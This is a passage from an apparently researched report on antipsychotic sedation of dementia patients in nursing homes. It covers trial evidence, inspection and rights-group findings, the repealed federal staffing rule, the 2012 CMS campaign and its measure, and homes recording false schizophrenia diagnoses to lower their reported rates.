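A later online version, tested in 149 homes during the pandemic, did reduce the use of psychotropic drugs, by 20 percent. McDermid, Henley and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the iWHELD digital person-centered care program on quality of life*, also found better quality of life, but no overall improvement in agitation. Residents' quality of life can therefore improve without their becoming calmer, and a home that judged the program only by how quiet its residents were would have considered it a failure.

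### What the program cost

Ballard and colleagues report that WHELD saved money. The program cost £2,713 per resident over nine months, while health and social care cost £4,740 less per resident than in the other homes, a net saving of about £2,000. But £4,399 of the £4,740 came from lower accommodation charges, and it is hard to see how staff training would make a home reduce its fees. The WHELD homes were already cheaper before the trial began, and that difference would explain about half of the gap.

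Without the accommodation charges, the saving shrinks to £341 per resident, nearly all of it because residents used family doctors and practice nurses less. On those figures, the program cost about £2,400 more per resident than it saved, or roughly £260 a month. That may well be a reasonable price for improving residents' lives, but a home would have to fund it.

### Why homes rarely adopt non-drug care

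Much of the non-drug care that homes can buy has never been shown to work. Ballard (2020) reports that only four of 170 training manuals for person-centered care had evidence that they worked, and that no non-drug therapy had come into widespread routine use in care homes. Steinberg cites a review of 40 trials of non-drug care in nursing homes and similar settings, in which 40 percent had statistically significant results and only two had results large enough to matter clinically.

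Some programs have done better. In one English trial with 347 residents, nine months of intensive staff training halved antipsychotic prescriptions without making behavior worse. Ballard, Orrell and colleagues also found fairly good evidence for activities that residents enjoy and for reminiscence therapy, which uses photographs or mementoes to help residents talk about their past. Results for music and exercise were less consistent.

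All of this takes much more staff time than giving out tablets, which takes a few minutes. An hour a week for each of 25 residents with dementia is 25 hours of staff time, well over half of a full-time job, unless several residents can share an activity. Staff in the WHELD homes mentioned time pressure in interviews, and the therapists said that champions needed a lot of help before they felt confident teaching their colleagues.

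Staff turnover makes the training harder to sustain. Such programs need four to nine months to take hold, according to NIHR Evidence, and a home whose champion leaves after a year may have to start again almost from the beginning. Some homes kept parts of WHELD going, and staff from nine of them described lasting benefits 9 to 12 months after the trial ended.

Antipsychotic use rose sharply in English homes during the pandemic. McDermid, Ballard and colleagues found that the homes with the heaviest use had no more sick days or temporary shifts than the others, so short staffing cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers did not measure how well staff were trained or how individual doctors prescribed, either of which could matter more.

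Sometimes a home finds the cause of agitation and uses the drugs anyway. Knowable Magazine's *Meds are often the go-to for dementia patients* (2026) describes Bobby Tweed, a 78-year-old man with dementia in a Tennessee nursing home. After he scuffled with another resident, staff called him agitated. He had a urinary tract infection at the time, which can cause sudden confusion, and doctors treated it. According to his family's lawsuit, staff also gave him psychotropic drugs without the family's knowledge or consent, and relatives who visited could not wake him. According to the article, federal auditors reported in 2026 that American homes often still used antipsychotics without first trying the non-drug care that the rules require.

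Non-drug care may not be enough for the most dangerous behavior. Husebo and colleagues excluded residents whose main problem was severe aggression, and the larger WHELD trial excluded homes that were failing inspections. Steinberg describes an 84-year-old woman with paranoid delusions who threatens other residents. He doubts that training and tailored activities would calm her, but he thinks they might make it easier to take her off an antipsychotic later.

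Most residents are not like her, but a home has little financial reason to offer them an hour of company. More than half the cost of WHELD training was the champions' working time, which a home would normally have to pay for. The savings on doctors' visits went to the National Health Service.

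## What inspectors and families reported from inside care homes

Trials and prescription records show what antipsychotics did to patients on average. They show much less about why staff gave the drug to a particular resident, and whether they wanted to end her distress or someone else's. Inspectors' interviews and families' accounts are better evidence of this, although the cases that reach an inspector, a rights group or a court are probably worse than most.

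### Forty inspections

*Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), a report by the federal health department's internal auditors (HHS OIG), draws on 40 nursing home inspections that CMS completed between 2018 and 2021. These were special inspections focused on dementia care or schizophrenia, and the auditors chose them partly because they included citations for misusing antipsychotics. The auditors acknowledged that this sample can show how misuse happens but not how often. They did not independently verify the facts the inspectors reported.

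Many of the residents had done nothing dangerous. Some had repeatedly asked for help or signaled that they needed the bathroom. A Pennsylvania home gave an antipsychotic to a woman more than a hundred years old because she carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies." The home's psychiatrist acknowledged that this was not a delusion that would justify the drug. A Virginia home said it medicated a woman with dementia because she yelled at night. Her family said she made noise when staff took a long time to answer her call light, and inspectors cited the home for chemical restraint. The same home admitted restraining a man with an antipsychotic because he kept trying to get back into bed after staff had put him in his wheelchair.

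One psychiatrist told an inspector that the drugs were more for the benefit of the staff. A director of nursing said that "medication is fastest and easiest." Another psychiatrist said that a man on monthly injections would do fine without them, but that the home didn't have enough staff to deal with his behavior.

In some cases staff already knew how to calm a resident without drugs. A 102-year-old woman fought the aides who changed her brief, but calmed down and cooperated when a nurse explained what was happening. Another woman hated the shower spray and was much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup. Both received antipsychotics anyway. Staff had not added the cup to the second woman's care plan, so an aide who did not know her would probably have used the shower.

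Other residents were ill. When a psychologist noted that one man seemed a little more agitated, his doctor raised his dose. The man turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from the hospital much better, and even singing, but nobody reconsidered the higher dose.

In some of the cases inspectors found, the drugs seem to have continued because nobody was paying attention, rather than because they made the staff's work easier. Staff at a New York home described one resident as "never aggressive." He kept quietly to his room, and the home could give no reason for his medication. A Utah home kept giving an antipsychotic for weeks after the medical director had ordered staff to stop, and a Vermont home gave a man twice the ordered dose for a month.

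### Doctors and pharmacists who did not intervene

In every home, the consultant pharmacist and the medical director are supposed to notice chemical restraint. The pharmacist reviews residents' drugs each month and sends any concerns to the resident's doctor, who must act on them or explain why not. If the doctor does neither, the medical director, a doctor responsible for the quality of care in the home, is supposed to step in.

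According to HHS OIG, one pharmacist reviewed a resident's drugs six times without pointing out that the resident had no diagnosis or serious symptom to justify an antipsychotic. She stayed on the drug for nearly a year and came off it only after the inspection. A pharmacist in New York never recommended lower doses, believing this was somebody else's job. Other pharmacists did recommend them, but doctors ignored the advice. Over about a year and a half, one medical director received five recommendations to reduce a resident's dose and neither acted on them nor gave a reason.

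That medical director was also the resident's own doctor. This removes a safeguard, because when a doctor ignores a pharmacist's advice, the pharmacist has to take the matter to the medical director, who is the same person. In Mississippi, a medical director who treated most of the residents in his nursing home signed their monthly orders without reading them.

The auditors made four recommendations. CMS replied in November 2025, before publication.

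| Recommendation | Reply from CMS |
|---|---|
| Give homes better guidance on dementia care, and give the public more information about it | Neither agreed nor disagreed. It had revised its guidance to inspectors in November 2024 and asked the auditors to close the matter. |
| Hold medical directors to their role | Disagreed. It can penalize a nursing home but not an individual doctor. |
| Hold pharmacists to their role | Disagreed, for the same reason. |
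| Help homes improve their written policies | Neither agreed nor disagreed. It lacked the money to help some 15,000 homes individually. |

CMS had a fair point about its legal powers, and in response the auditors reworded the second and third recommendations to emphasize training. HHS OIG's website still listed all four recommendations as open, with the next update expected in May 2027.

CMS also argued that its inspections worked because they had uncovered the misuse. That was true in these 40 homes, but CMS conducts the special dementia inspections only as funds allow, and it told the auditors that even its requested budget for 2026 would cover just 65 percent of its required inspections.

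### What sedation was like

The inspectors also interviewed residents, but the brief contains little about how the drugs felt. Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy group, asked about this in an investigation published in 2018. Between October 2016 and March 2017, its researchers visited 109 nursing homes in six states. Most of the homes had above-average antipsychotic use. The researchers interviewed 323 people, including 74 residents, 36 relatives and 90 staff.

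Walter L., an 81-year-old in Texas, said the drugs "get me so I can't think." His wife once leaned him against a wall, and when she came back three hours later he had not moved. Madeline C., an 87-year-old in Illinois, said that after she complained about being shut in a locked unit with nothing to do, "suddenly I was very sleepy." Joan D., 75, hid her tablets in her dinner roll. Her daughter described her as a zombie with no fight left, but suspected that Joan had "learned to keep it contained."

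Relatives could also mistake a drug's effects for old age. When Laura F.'s 90-year-old mother became incoherent, Laura assumed her age was the cause. Her mother could talk and read again after the home stopped the risperidone she had been taking for more than two years. A nurse told another woman's daughter that her mother was just "getting older." If families and staff both expect decline, heavy sedation may not alarm them.

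Several people linked the drugs to particular chores. Alma G. said her sister received an antipsychotic on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, her shower days, and slept through lunch and supper. A social worker at a Texas home said, "We give meds before their showers." Another said that constant cries of "help me, help me, help me" were among the most common reasons for a prescription. Most staff Human Rights Watch interviewed denied using the drugs for convenience, and some seem to have sincerely believed that nothing else would help.

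This testimony has serious limits. The researchers could not see most residents' medical records, and not all of the residents said they had taken an antipsychotic. Dementia itself can make people confused and withdrawn. Human Rights Watch reports that the sedation ended when residents came off the drug in all but one of the cases it presents in detail. This suggests that the drugs caused the sedation, but Walter, Madeline and Joan had all moved to a different home, and better care there might explain part of their recovery. Laura F.'s mother is a stronger example because she improved without moving.

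The selection of witnesses could bias the picture in either direction. Families who were grateful for the drugs had less reason to seek out a human rights group. Residents with severe dementia and no visitors, who are the easiest to sedate without anyone objecting, could hardly take part. There is little doubt that the drugs sedate people, since they caused sedation far more often than placebo in CATIE-AD. The interviews also show that some residents knew what was happening to them and hated it.

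Residents often had not agreed to the drugs they were given, although federal law gives them the right to know about a treatment in advance and to refuse it without penalty. A former administrator told Human Rights Watch that homes would call a relative, play down the risks and then mention that the resident was already on the drug.

### Marjorie Tingley and the aides she hit

Refusing the drugs can put a resident's place in the home at risk. Walter L. said staff threatened to remove him when he asked not to have them. *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) describes a dispute in Michigan that went to court.

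In December 2024 the dementia unit at Vista Grande Villa, a senior living community, emailed the sons of 85-year-old Marjorie Tingley to say that she was a major safety threat. According to the unit's behavior logs, she had hit, kicked or elbowed aides on at least 10 days in the previous month. The unit wanted permission to sedate her, but her sons wanted to keep her off the drugs. One of them, Mark Tingley, was worried by the FDA's warning about deaths. The dispute continued into 2025, and the family later sued, alleging emotional abuse and wrongful eviction. In its response, Vista Grande called the drugs she had received "routine medication." The case was still pending when Rau wrote about it in September 2026.

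The aides shouldn't have had to accept being kicked every few days, and Vista Grande did ask the family first. The American Psychiatric Association's guidelines allow an antipsychotic for dangerous behavior in dementia, but only after staff have tried other approaches.

But the logs also contain clues to another approach. In them, Tingley hit out while aides were changing her briefs, dressing her, bathing her or helping her in the bathroom. To a woman who no longer recognizes the aides, this may feel like an assault by strangers. She may also have hit nobody on as many as 20 days that month, and comparing who had helped her on those days, and how, might have been useful. A count of blows is a fairly good measure of the danger to the aides, but it can't show whether she was frightened or in pain.

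"Routine" is an odd word for a response to a major safety threat, though it may be accurate in the sense that such prescriptions are common. Rau cites an estimate that one in four Medicare beneficiaries with dementia receives a potentially inappropriate prescription for an antipsychotic or another drug that acts on the brain. The federal restraint rules may not have protected Tingley, because they cover nursing homes, while states regulate assisted living.

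### Violence between residents

Other residents can be in more danger than the aides, since they are frail and live in the home. Michigan Public's *Violence repeatedly erupts in dementia care despite warnings, inspections show* (2026) cites a Cornell University study of 10 nursing homes in New York State, which estimated that 5 percent of residents were physically assaulted in a month. Since the start of 2024, CMS has cited nursing homes at least 700 times for serious failures to protect residents from one another.

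Gladys Lynch, 96, lived in a memory care unit in Minnesota, where another resident with severe dementia kept coming into her room. Aides repeatedly reported that this woman was aggressive, told managers that her medications were not working and pressed for new ones. A nurse warned the woman's doctor that it was "only a matter of time" before she hurt someone. One morning in the fall of 2025, the woman pushed Lynch, who hit her head on the floor and died five days later. Lynch had pressed her alert pendant repeatedly, and aides arrived 13 minutes after the first press.

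The staff who asked for stronger drugs in this case wanted to protect the other residents, and they turned out to be right about the danger. The trial evidence for antipsychotics is also strongest for severe aggression. Sedating a violent woman to protect her neighbors serves more than the home's convenience, even if the drug does nothing for her own distress.

Yet the drugs she was already taking had not prevented the attack, and simpler precautions had also failed. Lynch's daughter had complained that staff did not consistently lock her mother's door. State investigators held the facility responsible for neglect because it knew of the violence and had not taken effective measures. The facility has asked the state to reconsider, and its owner says such behavior is hard to predict or prevent.

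These cases also involved unrecognized needs. In Virginia, a man with dementia kicked Linda Twiddy so badly that she never walked again. He had chronic back pain that he couldn't tell anyone about, and his behavior usually changed when he had a urinary tract infection. One aide could sometimes calm him by putting a New England Patriots game on television. In California, Attilio Cecchetto, a 92-year-old who moaned and yelled because of his dementia, died after an attack in the room he shared with a man who couldn't tolerate noise. Staff had moved that man eight times in four months. Sedating either man might have prevented the attack, as might putting them in different rooms. The roommate has pleaded not guilty, and the home's owner denies negligence.

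### Staffing and the repealed federal rule

A home can assign an aide to watch a dangerous resident all day, but Michigan Public reports that many lack the staff to keep this up. Some assisted living facilities tell families to hire an aide themselves, which can cost thousands of dollars a month.

A 2024 federal rule would have set the first national minimum for hours of nursing care. According to Healthcare Dive, homes would have needed a registered nurse on site at all times and 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. At least 2.45 of those hours would have had to come from nurse aides, according to AHA, the hospitals' trade association. For a unit of 40 residents, that is 98 hours of aides' time a day, or about four aides on duty at once. Watching a single resident around the clock would take 24 of those hours, almost a quarter. CMS calculated that 79 percent of homes would have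 to hire more people to reach 3.48 hours. Experts cited by Human Rights Watch had put the minimum for adequate care at 4.1 to 4.8 hours.

Homes may not need more staff to reduce ordinary sedation, however. A director of nursing in Kansas told Human Rights Watch that her home had halved its antipsychotic use in six months without adding aides, though it did hire more people to run activities. Her residents' doctor had warned that they were "all going to go crazy," and she had to overrule staff who wanted to restart the drugs at the first sign of trouble. A nurse at another Kansas home, where 55 percent of residents had been on antipsychotics, said residents took up less of the staff's time once they were off the drugs. Heavily sedated people had needed wheelchairs and more help with everyday tasks.

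These success stories come from the people responsible for them, and homes that tried and failed would be less eager to talk. But they fit with a 2015 finding by congressional auditors that leadership, training and staff numbers explained more of the variation in antipsychotic use than residents' conditions did. Staff numbers probably matter most at night and with the few residents who are truly dangerous. For a woman who dislikes the shower, it may be enough for someone to write down that she prefers a cup.

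The staffing rule never took full effect. The nursing home industry argued it could not find the workers, and by one estimate, the rule would cost $6.8 billion, 50 percent more than the government expected. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule in April 2025. That summer Congress barred enforcement for about ten years, and in September CMS dropped its appeal, according to Fierce Healthcare.

CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) formally ended the standards in December. CMS cited the new law, which barred it from enforcing them until September 30, 2034. HHS (2025) presented the repeal as a way to expand access to care in rural and tribal areas, where homes might have found it hardest to hire. LeadingAge (2025), which represents nonprofit homes, welcomed the end of a "one-size-fits-all" standard. PHI, which advocates for care workers, objected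 that the repeal ignored decades of evidence linking staffing to the quality of care.

Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee saw the move as a political favor. The committee's minority staff report, *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), notes that nursing home executives gave millions of dollars to President Trump's super PAC, and that researchers had projected the rule would save 13,000 lives a year. The report is openly partisan, and the projection covers deaths in general, not deaths from sedation specifically. The report's sponsors have introduced a bill that would require a nurse in every home at all times.

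For now, homes must have a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day, much as they did during the Senate hearings of the 1970s. They must also assess what their residents need, but each home decides how many aides that requires at night.

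## The federal campaign of 2012 and its count of drugged residents

More than a decade before the fight over the staffing rule, CMS tried a cheaper way to reduce chemical restraint by counting the residents on antipsychotics in each nursing home, publishing the figures and pressing homes to lower them. The published rate has since fallen by about 40 percent. It is uncertain how much of that fall the campaign caused, and even less certain how the fall affected residents.

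### The audit of 2011

The campaign began with an audit that a member of Congress had requested. HHS OIG's *Medicare Atypical Antipsychotic Drug Claims for Elderly Nursing Home Residents*, published in May 2011, examined the first half of 2007. About 14 percent of the 2.1 million elderly people in nursing homes had at least one Medicare claim for a newer antipsychotic. The auditors reviewed medical records and concluded that 83 percent of the claims were for off-label conditions, meaning anything other than schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. In 88 percent of the claims, the resident had dementia, the condition named in the FDA's boxed warning. The last two figures are percentages of claims, so a resident who refilled a prescription every month counted several times.

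The auditors also found that homes had broken federal standards on unnecessary drugs in 22 percent of cases, for example by giving too high a dose or continuing the drug for too long. In *Overmedication of Nursing Home Patients Troubling*, a statement published the same week, Inspector General Daniel Levinson (2011) wrote that families, taxpayers and residents "should be outraged." He accepted that most doctors and homes meant well.

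CMS rejected one of the audit's recommendations, that it find a way to collect the diagnosis behind each prescription. It said that prescriptions usually don't include a diagnosis and that pharmacies don't have to put one on their bills. The auditors answered that without a diagnosis, CMS could not tell what the drugs were for. CMS then built its campaign around a measure that depends on diagnoses reported by the nursing homes.

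### Partners, tools and targets

On March 29, 2012, CMS began its campaign, the National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes. Its partners included AMDA (a society of nursing home doctors), the two main nursing home associations, and groups that represent residents. Each state formed its own coalition. CMS (2012) sent homes a training series called Hand in Hand and recommended alternatives to antipsychotics, such as assigning the same aides to a resident each day, treating pain, and taking people outdoors. In July 2012, it began publishing each home's antipsychotic use on Nursing Home Compare, its website for people choosing a home.

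The first target was to cut antipsychotic use by 15 percent by the end of 2012. The cut was relative to the starting rate, so the national rate had to fall from 23.9 percent to about 20.3 percent. Homes met the target a year late, but CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care exceeds goal* (2014) announced the reduction of 15.1 percent by the end of 2013 as a success. The Center for Medicare Advocacy called the claim overstated.

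CMS next asked homes to cut the 2011 rate by 25 percent by the end of 2015 and by 30 percent by the end of 2016, and homes beat both targets. CMS set its last target in *Data show National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care achieves goals* (2017), which called for a 15 percent reduction by the end of 2019 only for homes that still had high rates.

Advocates for residents thought CMS had asked for too little. The Long Term Care Community Coalition's *A Decade of Drugging* (2022) calculates that cuts of 20 percent a year, roughly the pace of the first target, would have brought the rate down to 2.6 percent by 2021. That assumes almost nobody needs the drugs, but in the Devanand trial some patients who had improved on risperidone relapsed when they stopped it, and CMS has said it does not expect the rate to reach zero. The coalition also projected a rate of 8.3 percent with cuts of 10 percent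 a year, which is easier to defend as an aim.

### What the measure counts

CMS calculates the antipsychotic measure from the resident assessments that homes submit. The measure is the percentage of long-stay residents who received an antipsychotic in the seven days before their assessment. Long-stay residents are those who have spent at least 101 days in the home in total, without living elsewhere for 30 or more days in a row. CMS excludes residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome from the measure.

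Suppose a hypothetical home has 100 long-stay residents, 10 of whom have schizophrenia. The count excludes those 10, whatever drugs they take. If 18 of the other 90 received an antipsychotic in the week before their assessments, the home's rate is 20 percent. To achieve a 15 percent reduction, the home has to take three of those 18 off antipsychotics, which brings the rate to 16.7 percent.

The measure covers residents with and without dementia, which Crystal and colleagues say was meant to discourage underreporting. If CMS had counted only people with dementia, a home could have lowered its rate by failing to record the dementia. Fewer than half of long-stay residents had a recorded diagnosis of dementia in 2016. Among those who did, 21.0 percent were on an antipsychotic, down from 29.9 percent in 2011.

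A single percentage does not show dose, short-term use or the reason for treatment. A resident whose dose has been cut by three quarters still counts, so a home gets no credit for a careful reduction until she stops the drug entirely. Assessments are quarterly, so a short course of haloperidol between two of them is not counted. A man whose terrifying hallucinations respond to risperidone counts against the home as much as a woman whom staff sedate before her bath. A resident with bipolar disorder also counts, although the FDA has approved antipsychotics for that condition.

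Because homes supply the data, they can also lower the figure without changing anyone's treatment. Some gave residents false diagnoses of schizophrenia, which removed those residents from the count.

### The star rating

In February 2015 CMS added antipsychotic use to its star rating, which gives each home an overall score from one to five. The rating now included the long-stay measure and a separate one for short-stay residents who had newly started an antipsychotic. The percentages had been on the website for more than two years, but families had to look them up and work out what was normal. CMS (2018) told Congress that the stars help families compare homes more easily.

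A home that loses stars risks losing residents and the income they bring. This risk matters because homes otherwise have a financial reason to use the drugs. Crystal and colleagues point out that a home pays for its own staff, while Medicare usually pays for a long-stay resident's medication. Before the public ratings, a home that replaced an aide's time with a tablet saved money and was unlikely to face other consequences. The ratings still gave homes only a modest incentive to change, since antipsychotic use is one of many factors in the score.

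Publicity seems to have affected pride as well as income. A state official in Georgia spoke of "the powerful motivator of shame." Texas, which had the highest rate in the country for years, sent certified letters to the medical directors of the 100 homes with the heaviest use. By 2019 its rate had fallen by 57 percent, more than any other state's, although it had the most room to improve.

### How far the published rate fell

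The table gives the national rate at several points under the measure's original definition, which CMS changed in 2026. AMDA passed some of the figures on to its members in updates such as *Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2016). The most recent figure comes from CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*.

| Quarter | Long-stay residents on an antipsychotic | Source |
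|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2011 | 23.9% | CMS |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 | 20.2% | CMS |
| Fourth quarter of 2015 | 17.0% | AMDA |
| Third quarter of 2017 | 15.4% | AMDA |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 | 14.6% | AMDA |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 14.5% | Long Term Care Community Coalition |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 14.2% | CMS |

The starting rate is higher than the audit's 14 percent, probably because the measure covers only long-stay residents and includes older drugs such as haloperidol. Nearly all of the decline came before 2019. If every diagnosis were genuine, a fall of almost 10 percentage points among about a million long-stay residents would mean roughly 100,000 fewer people on an antipsychotic in a given week.

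### How much of the fall the campaign caused

The timing of the decline fits the campaign fairly well. Crystal and colleagues analyzed 21 million assessments from 2011 to 2016 and adjusted for changes in the residents and the homes. The odds that a resident was on an antipsychotic barely moved during 2011. By the end of 2012 the odds were 9 percent lower than at the start of 2011, and by the end of 2016 they were 45 percent lower.

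Not everyone accepts that the campaign caused the decline. The Long Term Care Community Coalition cites a 2018 study by Maust, Kim and colleagues, who suggested that antipsychotic use was already falling and that the campaign did not appear to speed up the decline. Their study period began in 2009, so they may have seen an earlier fall that had paused by 2011. As with the 1987 law, CMS applied the campaign to the whole country, which left no group of homes for comparison. Prosecutors were also pursuing the companies that had marketed the drugs to nursing homes. Between 2011 and 2016, the use of sleeping pills and similar sedatives, which were not part of the measure, fell by 43 percent, compared with 29 percent for antipsychotics. Either the campaign made doctors more careful with sedating drugs in general, or something else was reducing the use of both.

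Crystal and colleagues also interviewed 40 staff and doctors at 14 homes. Most had never heard of the National Partnership, but they knew that inspectors were watching antipsychotic use, and some homes tracked their own rates every month. The campaign could easily have influenced their behavior in this way without their knowing its name.

*The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings* (Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues, 2020) looked separately at the change to the star rating, using data on long-stay residents with dementia from 2013 to 2016. It used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the level and trend afterward. In the first quarter of the new ratings, antipsychotic use dropped by about half a percentage point among white and Black residents and by one point among Hispanic residents, who had started with the highest use. After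 that, use declined at the same pace as before.

The change to the star ratings seems to have produced a small, one-time drop on top of a decline that was already under way. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because CMS announced the change in September 2014 and some homes may have acted early. Crystal and colleagues' figures show a faster decline during 2015 than during 2014, but CMS also expanded its special dementia inspections in 2015, so the ratings may not be the reason.

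Another test of the campaign is whether residents who started an antipsychotic stopped taking it sooner. Shireman, Roma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration*, followed 43,668 new courses of treatment among 38,275 long-stay residents with dementia for up to six months each. They counted a gap of at least 30 days without the drug as stopping. The average course lasted 125.9 days before the campaign, 120.5 after it began and 120.6 after the change to the star ratings.

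The average gain of only five days understates the change because the researchers stopped counting at 180 days. A resident who took the drug for three years therefore counted the same as one who stopped after six months. The share who stopped within six months rose from about 40 percent to nearly 50 percent, and some of the additional people might otherwise have taken the drug for years. After adjustment for differences between residents and homes, residents who started the drug during the campaign stopped at a rate 17 percent higher than those who started before it. The change to the star ratings made no clear further difference.

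Even so, more than half of the residents were still on the drug after six months. Shireman and colleagues had no information on doses, so some of these residents may have been taking less. Doctors may also have become more selective, treating people with worse symptoms, who would be harder to take off the drug. Residents who started treatment in the later years were sicker on average and slightly more likely to be physically aggressive.

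If new courses of treatment became only a little shorter, most of the fall in the published rate must have had other causes. Doctors may have started fewer residents on the drugs or stopped giving them to long-term users, whom the study did not cover. The rest of the fall would come from diagnoses that excluded residents from the count. The number of residents in the study who started an antipsychotic did fall by about a third between 2012 and 2017, but part of that drop may only reflect a move to private Medicare plans, because the researchers left out residents who had them.

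The campaign probably caused a good part of the real decline, mostly by making doctors and homes slower to start residents on the drugs. The new star rating probably added little.

### What the targets left out

CMS said the campaign was meant to improve quality of life for people with dementia, but it set national targets only for antipsychotic use, not for distress, pain or quality of life. In 2014 it did promise to review the cases of residents who came off the drugs, to make sure they did not suffer an unnecessary decline in functioning or thinking. When it announced in 2017 that it had met its goals, the only results it gave were rates of antipsychotic use.

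That year *Reducing Excessive Use of Antipsychotic Agents in Nursing Homes* listed the effects on falls, strokes, deaths, behavior and quality of life among the unanswered questions. Two of the three people who wrote it had held senior posts at CMS around the time the campaign began, Donald Berwick as head of the agency and Alice Bonner as director of its nursing home division. Both had good reason to mention any benefits to residents that they knew of.

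The later studies of duration and of the star rating also dealt with prescribing, but Crystal and colleagues' data include some information on residents' behavior. Between 2011 and 2016, the share of long-stay residents with recorded physical aggression fell from 5.4 to 4.1 percent, and the share with recorded verbal aggression from 8.4 to 7.0 percent. If only the drugs had kept residents from hitting people, aggression should have risen as drug use declined. In relative terms, antipsychotic use fell by 21 percent among physically aggressive residents, who are among the most likely to benefit, and by 29 percent among all residents. This is only weak evidence that doctors were mainly stopping needless prescriptions, because use among aggressive residents started much higher and fell by more percentage points.

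But staff recorded the aggression, and the mix of residents changed over those years. The figures also don't show whether quiet residents were in pain. The first WHELD trial in England is a reason to be cautious, because residents whose homes reviewed their drugs without adding social contact may have ended up with worse symptoms, even though those homes would have looked successful on the American measure.

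Some homes made the kind of change the campaign was meant to encourage. A nurse told Crystal and colleagues about a man with dementia who kept urinating in the hallway. Staff tried redirecting him and taking him to the toilet, but neither worked. She then bought motion-activated lights at Walmart and stuck one to the back of his bedside commode, and he began using the commode. This would affect the measure only if he had been on an antipsychotic and the home had then stopped it.

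Other homes kept their rates low in ways that did not help residents. One doctor said his director of nursing did not want to admit anyone already on an antipsychotic, because "heaven forbid that will mess their numbers up." Turning people away would keep the home's rate low, but they would still be on the drug somewhere else, possibly with good reason.

### Inspections and penalties

CMS could penalize a home only if an inspector found that it had broken a rule, so a high published rate did not by itself lead to a fine. In May 2013 the agency introduced new guidance and mandatory training for inspectors, and required every standard inspection to include residents with dementia who were on antipsychotics. Citations for inappropriate use rose by nearly 20 percent from 2012 to 2013. In its *2014 Final Report & 2015 Expansion Project* (2015), CMS invited states to carry out more of the special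 dementia inspections it had tested the year before.

Inspectors classed only about one in 200 citations involving psychotropic drugs as having caused harm, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition. That seems implausibly low, given how many patients such drugs sedated in CATIE-AD. It may be partly because harm is hard to prove in an individual case, since a frail resident who falls or catches pneumonia might have done so without the drugs.

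CMS later concentrated on the homes that had not improved. In December 2017 it notified about 1,500 "late adopters," whose high rates had barely fallen, or had risen, since 2011. In *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of Non-Improving Late Adopters* (2019), CMS threatened penalties for 235 of these homes, which inspectors had cited at least twice since 2016 for unnecessary or psychotropic drugs. If inspectors found another violation involving chemical restraint, dementia care or psychotropic drugs, CMS would stop paying for new residents, usually after 15 days' notice. It would also impose a daily fine on the 41 homes with three or more earlier citations. These penalties applied even if the violation had only the potential to cause harm, which mattered because inspectors so seldom recorded actual harm.

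The other late adopters, more than 1,200 homes, faced only closer monitoring. CMS also kept homes off the list if they were in the top tenth for schizophrenia diagnoses. It may have assumed that these homes specialized in mental illness, but the exemption also protected any home that had invented the diagnoses.

CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* (2020) reports that the late adopters' average rate fell from 21.4 percent in late 2011 to 16.8 percent in late 2019, which beat their target. The threat of penalties may have helped, but CMS had picked these homes because their rates were unusually high in early 2017, and some of those rates would have fallen toward the average anyway.

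CMS let the policy on late adopters expire in July 2025 and referred inspectors to its revised manual, which had taken effect that April. Inspectors had previously cited homes for unnecessary psychotropic drugs and for chemical restraint in separate categories. CMS merged the first category into the second, so inspectors now cite a home under chemical restraint if it can't justify a resident's antipsychotic.

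The manual also puts more weight on residents' right to be fully informed about a psychotropic drug and to refuse it, according to Mondaq's *Long-Term Care Facilities Should Start Training for Upcoming Survey Changes*. Inspectors can also question the medical director. The Iowa Geriatric Education Center (2025) singled out consent when it briefed a coalition on the changes. By asking why a resident is on quetiapine, and whether the resident or family agreed to it, an inspector can learn things that can't be found in the published percentages. But this requires a visit, and CMS is short of money for inspections.

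## Schizophrenia diagnoses that removed residents from the count

A nursing home could also lower its reported antipsychotic rate by recording schizophrenia diagnoses for residents, because residents with that diagnosis were excluded from the count. Suppose 24 of a home's 100 long-stay residents are on an antipsychotic, or 24 percent. If staff add the diagnosis for 15 of those 24, the rate falls to 9 of 85, or 10.6 percent, without any change in prescriptions. To reach about the same rate honestly, the home would have to take 13 residents off antipsychotics.

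CMS had a good reason to exclude people with schizophrenia from the measure. They often need antipsychotics, so counting them would have made a home that admitted them look worse than one that turned them away. The measure also excludes people with Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, but schizophrenia accounts for 98 percent of the exclusions, according to *Refinement of the Nursing Home (NH) Antipsychotic Medication Measures TEP Summary Report* (2023) by Acumen, a company that CMS hired to help revise the measure.

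Schizophrenia usually begins in the teens or early adulthood. At least a fifth of patients develop it after 40, but a first diagnosis at 85 is hard to believe. It is easy to make one look plausible, though, because dementia can also cause delusions and hallucinations. The resident assessment has a single item for schizophrenia and related disorders, including schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with severe mood disturbances. A home could therefore use either diagnosis to remove a resident from the count.

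### Comparing assessments with medical bills

By 2016 CMS knew that some homes were recording schizophrenia diagnoses to improve their ratings, and it tested inspections aimed at the practice, according to HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022). The public learned of it mainly in September 2021, when The New York Times published "Phony Diagnoses Hide High Rates of Drugging at Nursing Homes." The newspaper reported that a rise in schizophrenia diagnoses had offset part of the decline in antipsychotic use, according to a summary by the health care research company Advisory Board (2021). CMS called such misclassification "unacceptable." David Gifford, chief medical officer of the American Health Care Association, which represents for-profit homes, said that if doctors were making false diagnoses to keep residents on the drugs, someone should report and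 investigate them. Inspectors also found cases in which the companies that owned the homes, rather than doctors, had given the instructions for these diagnoses.

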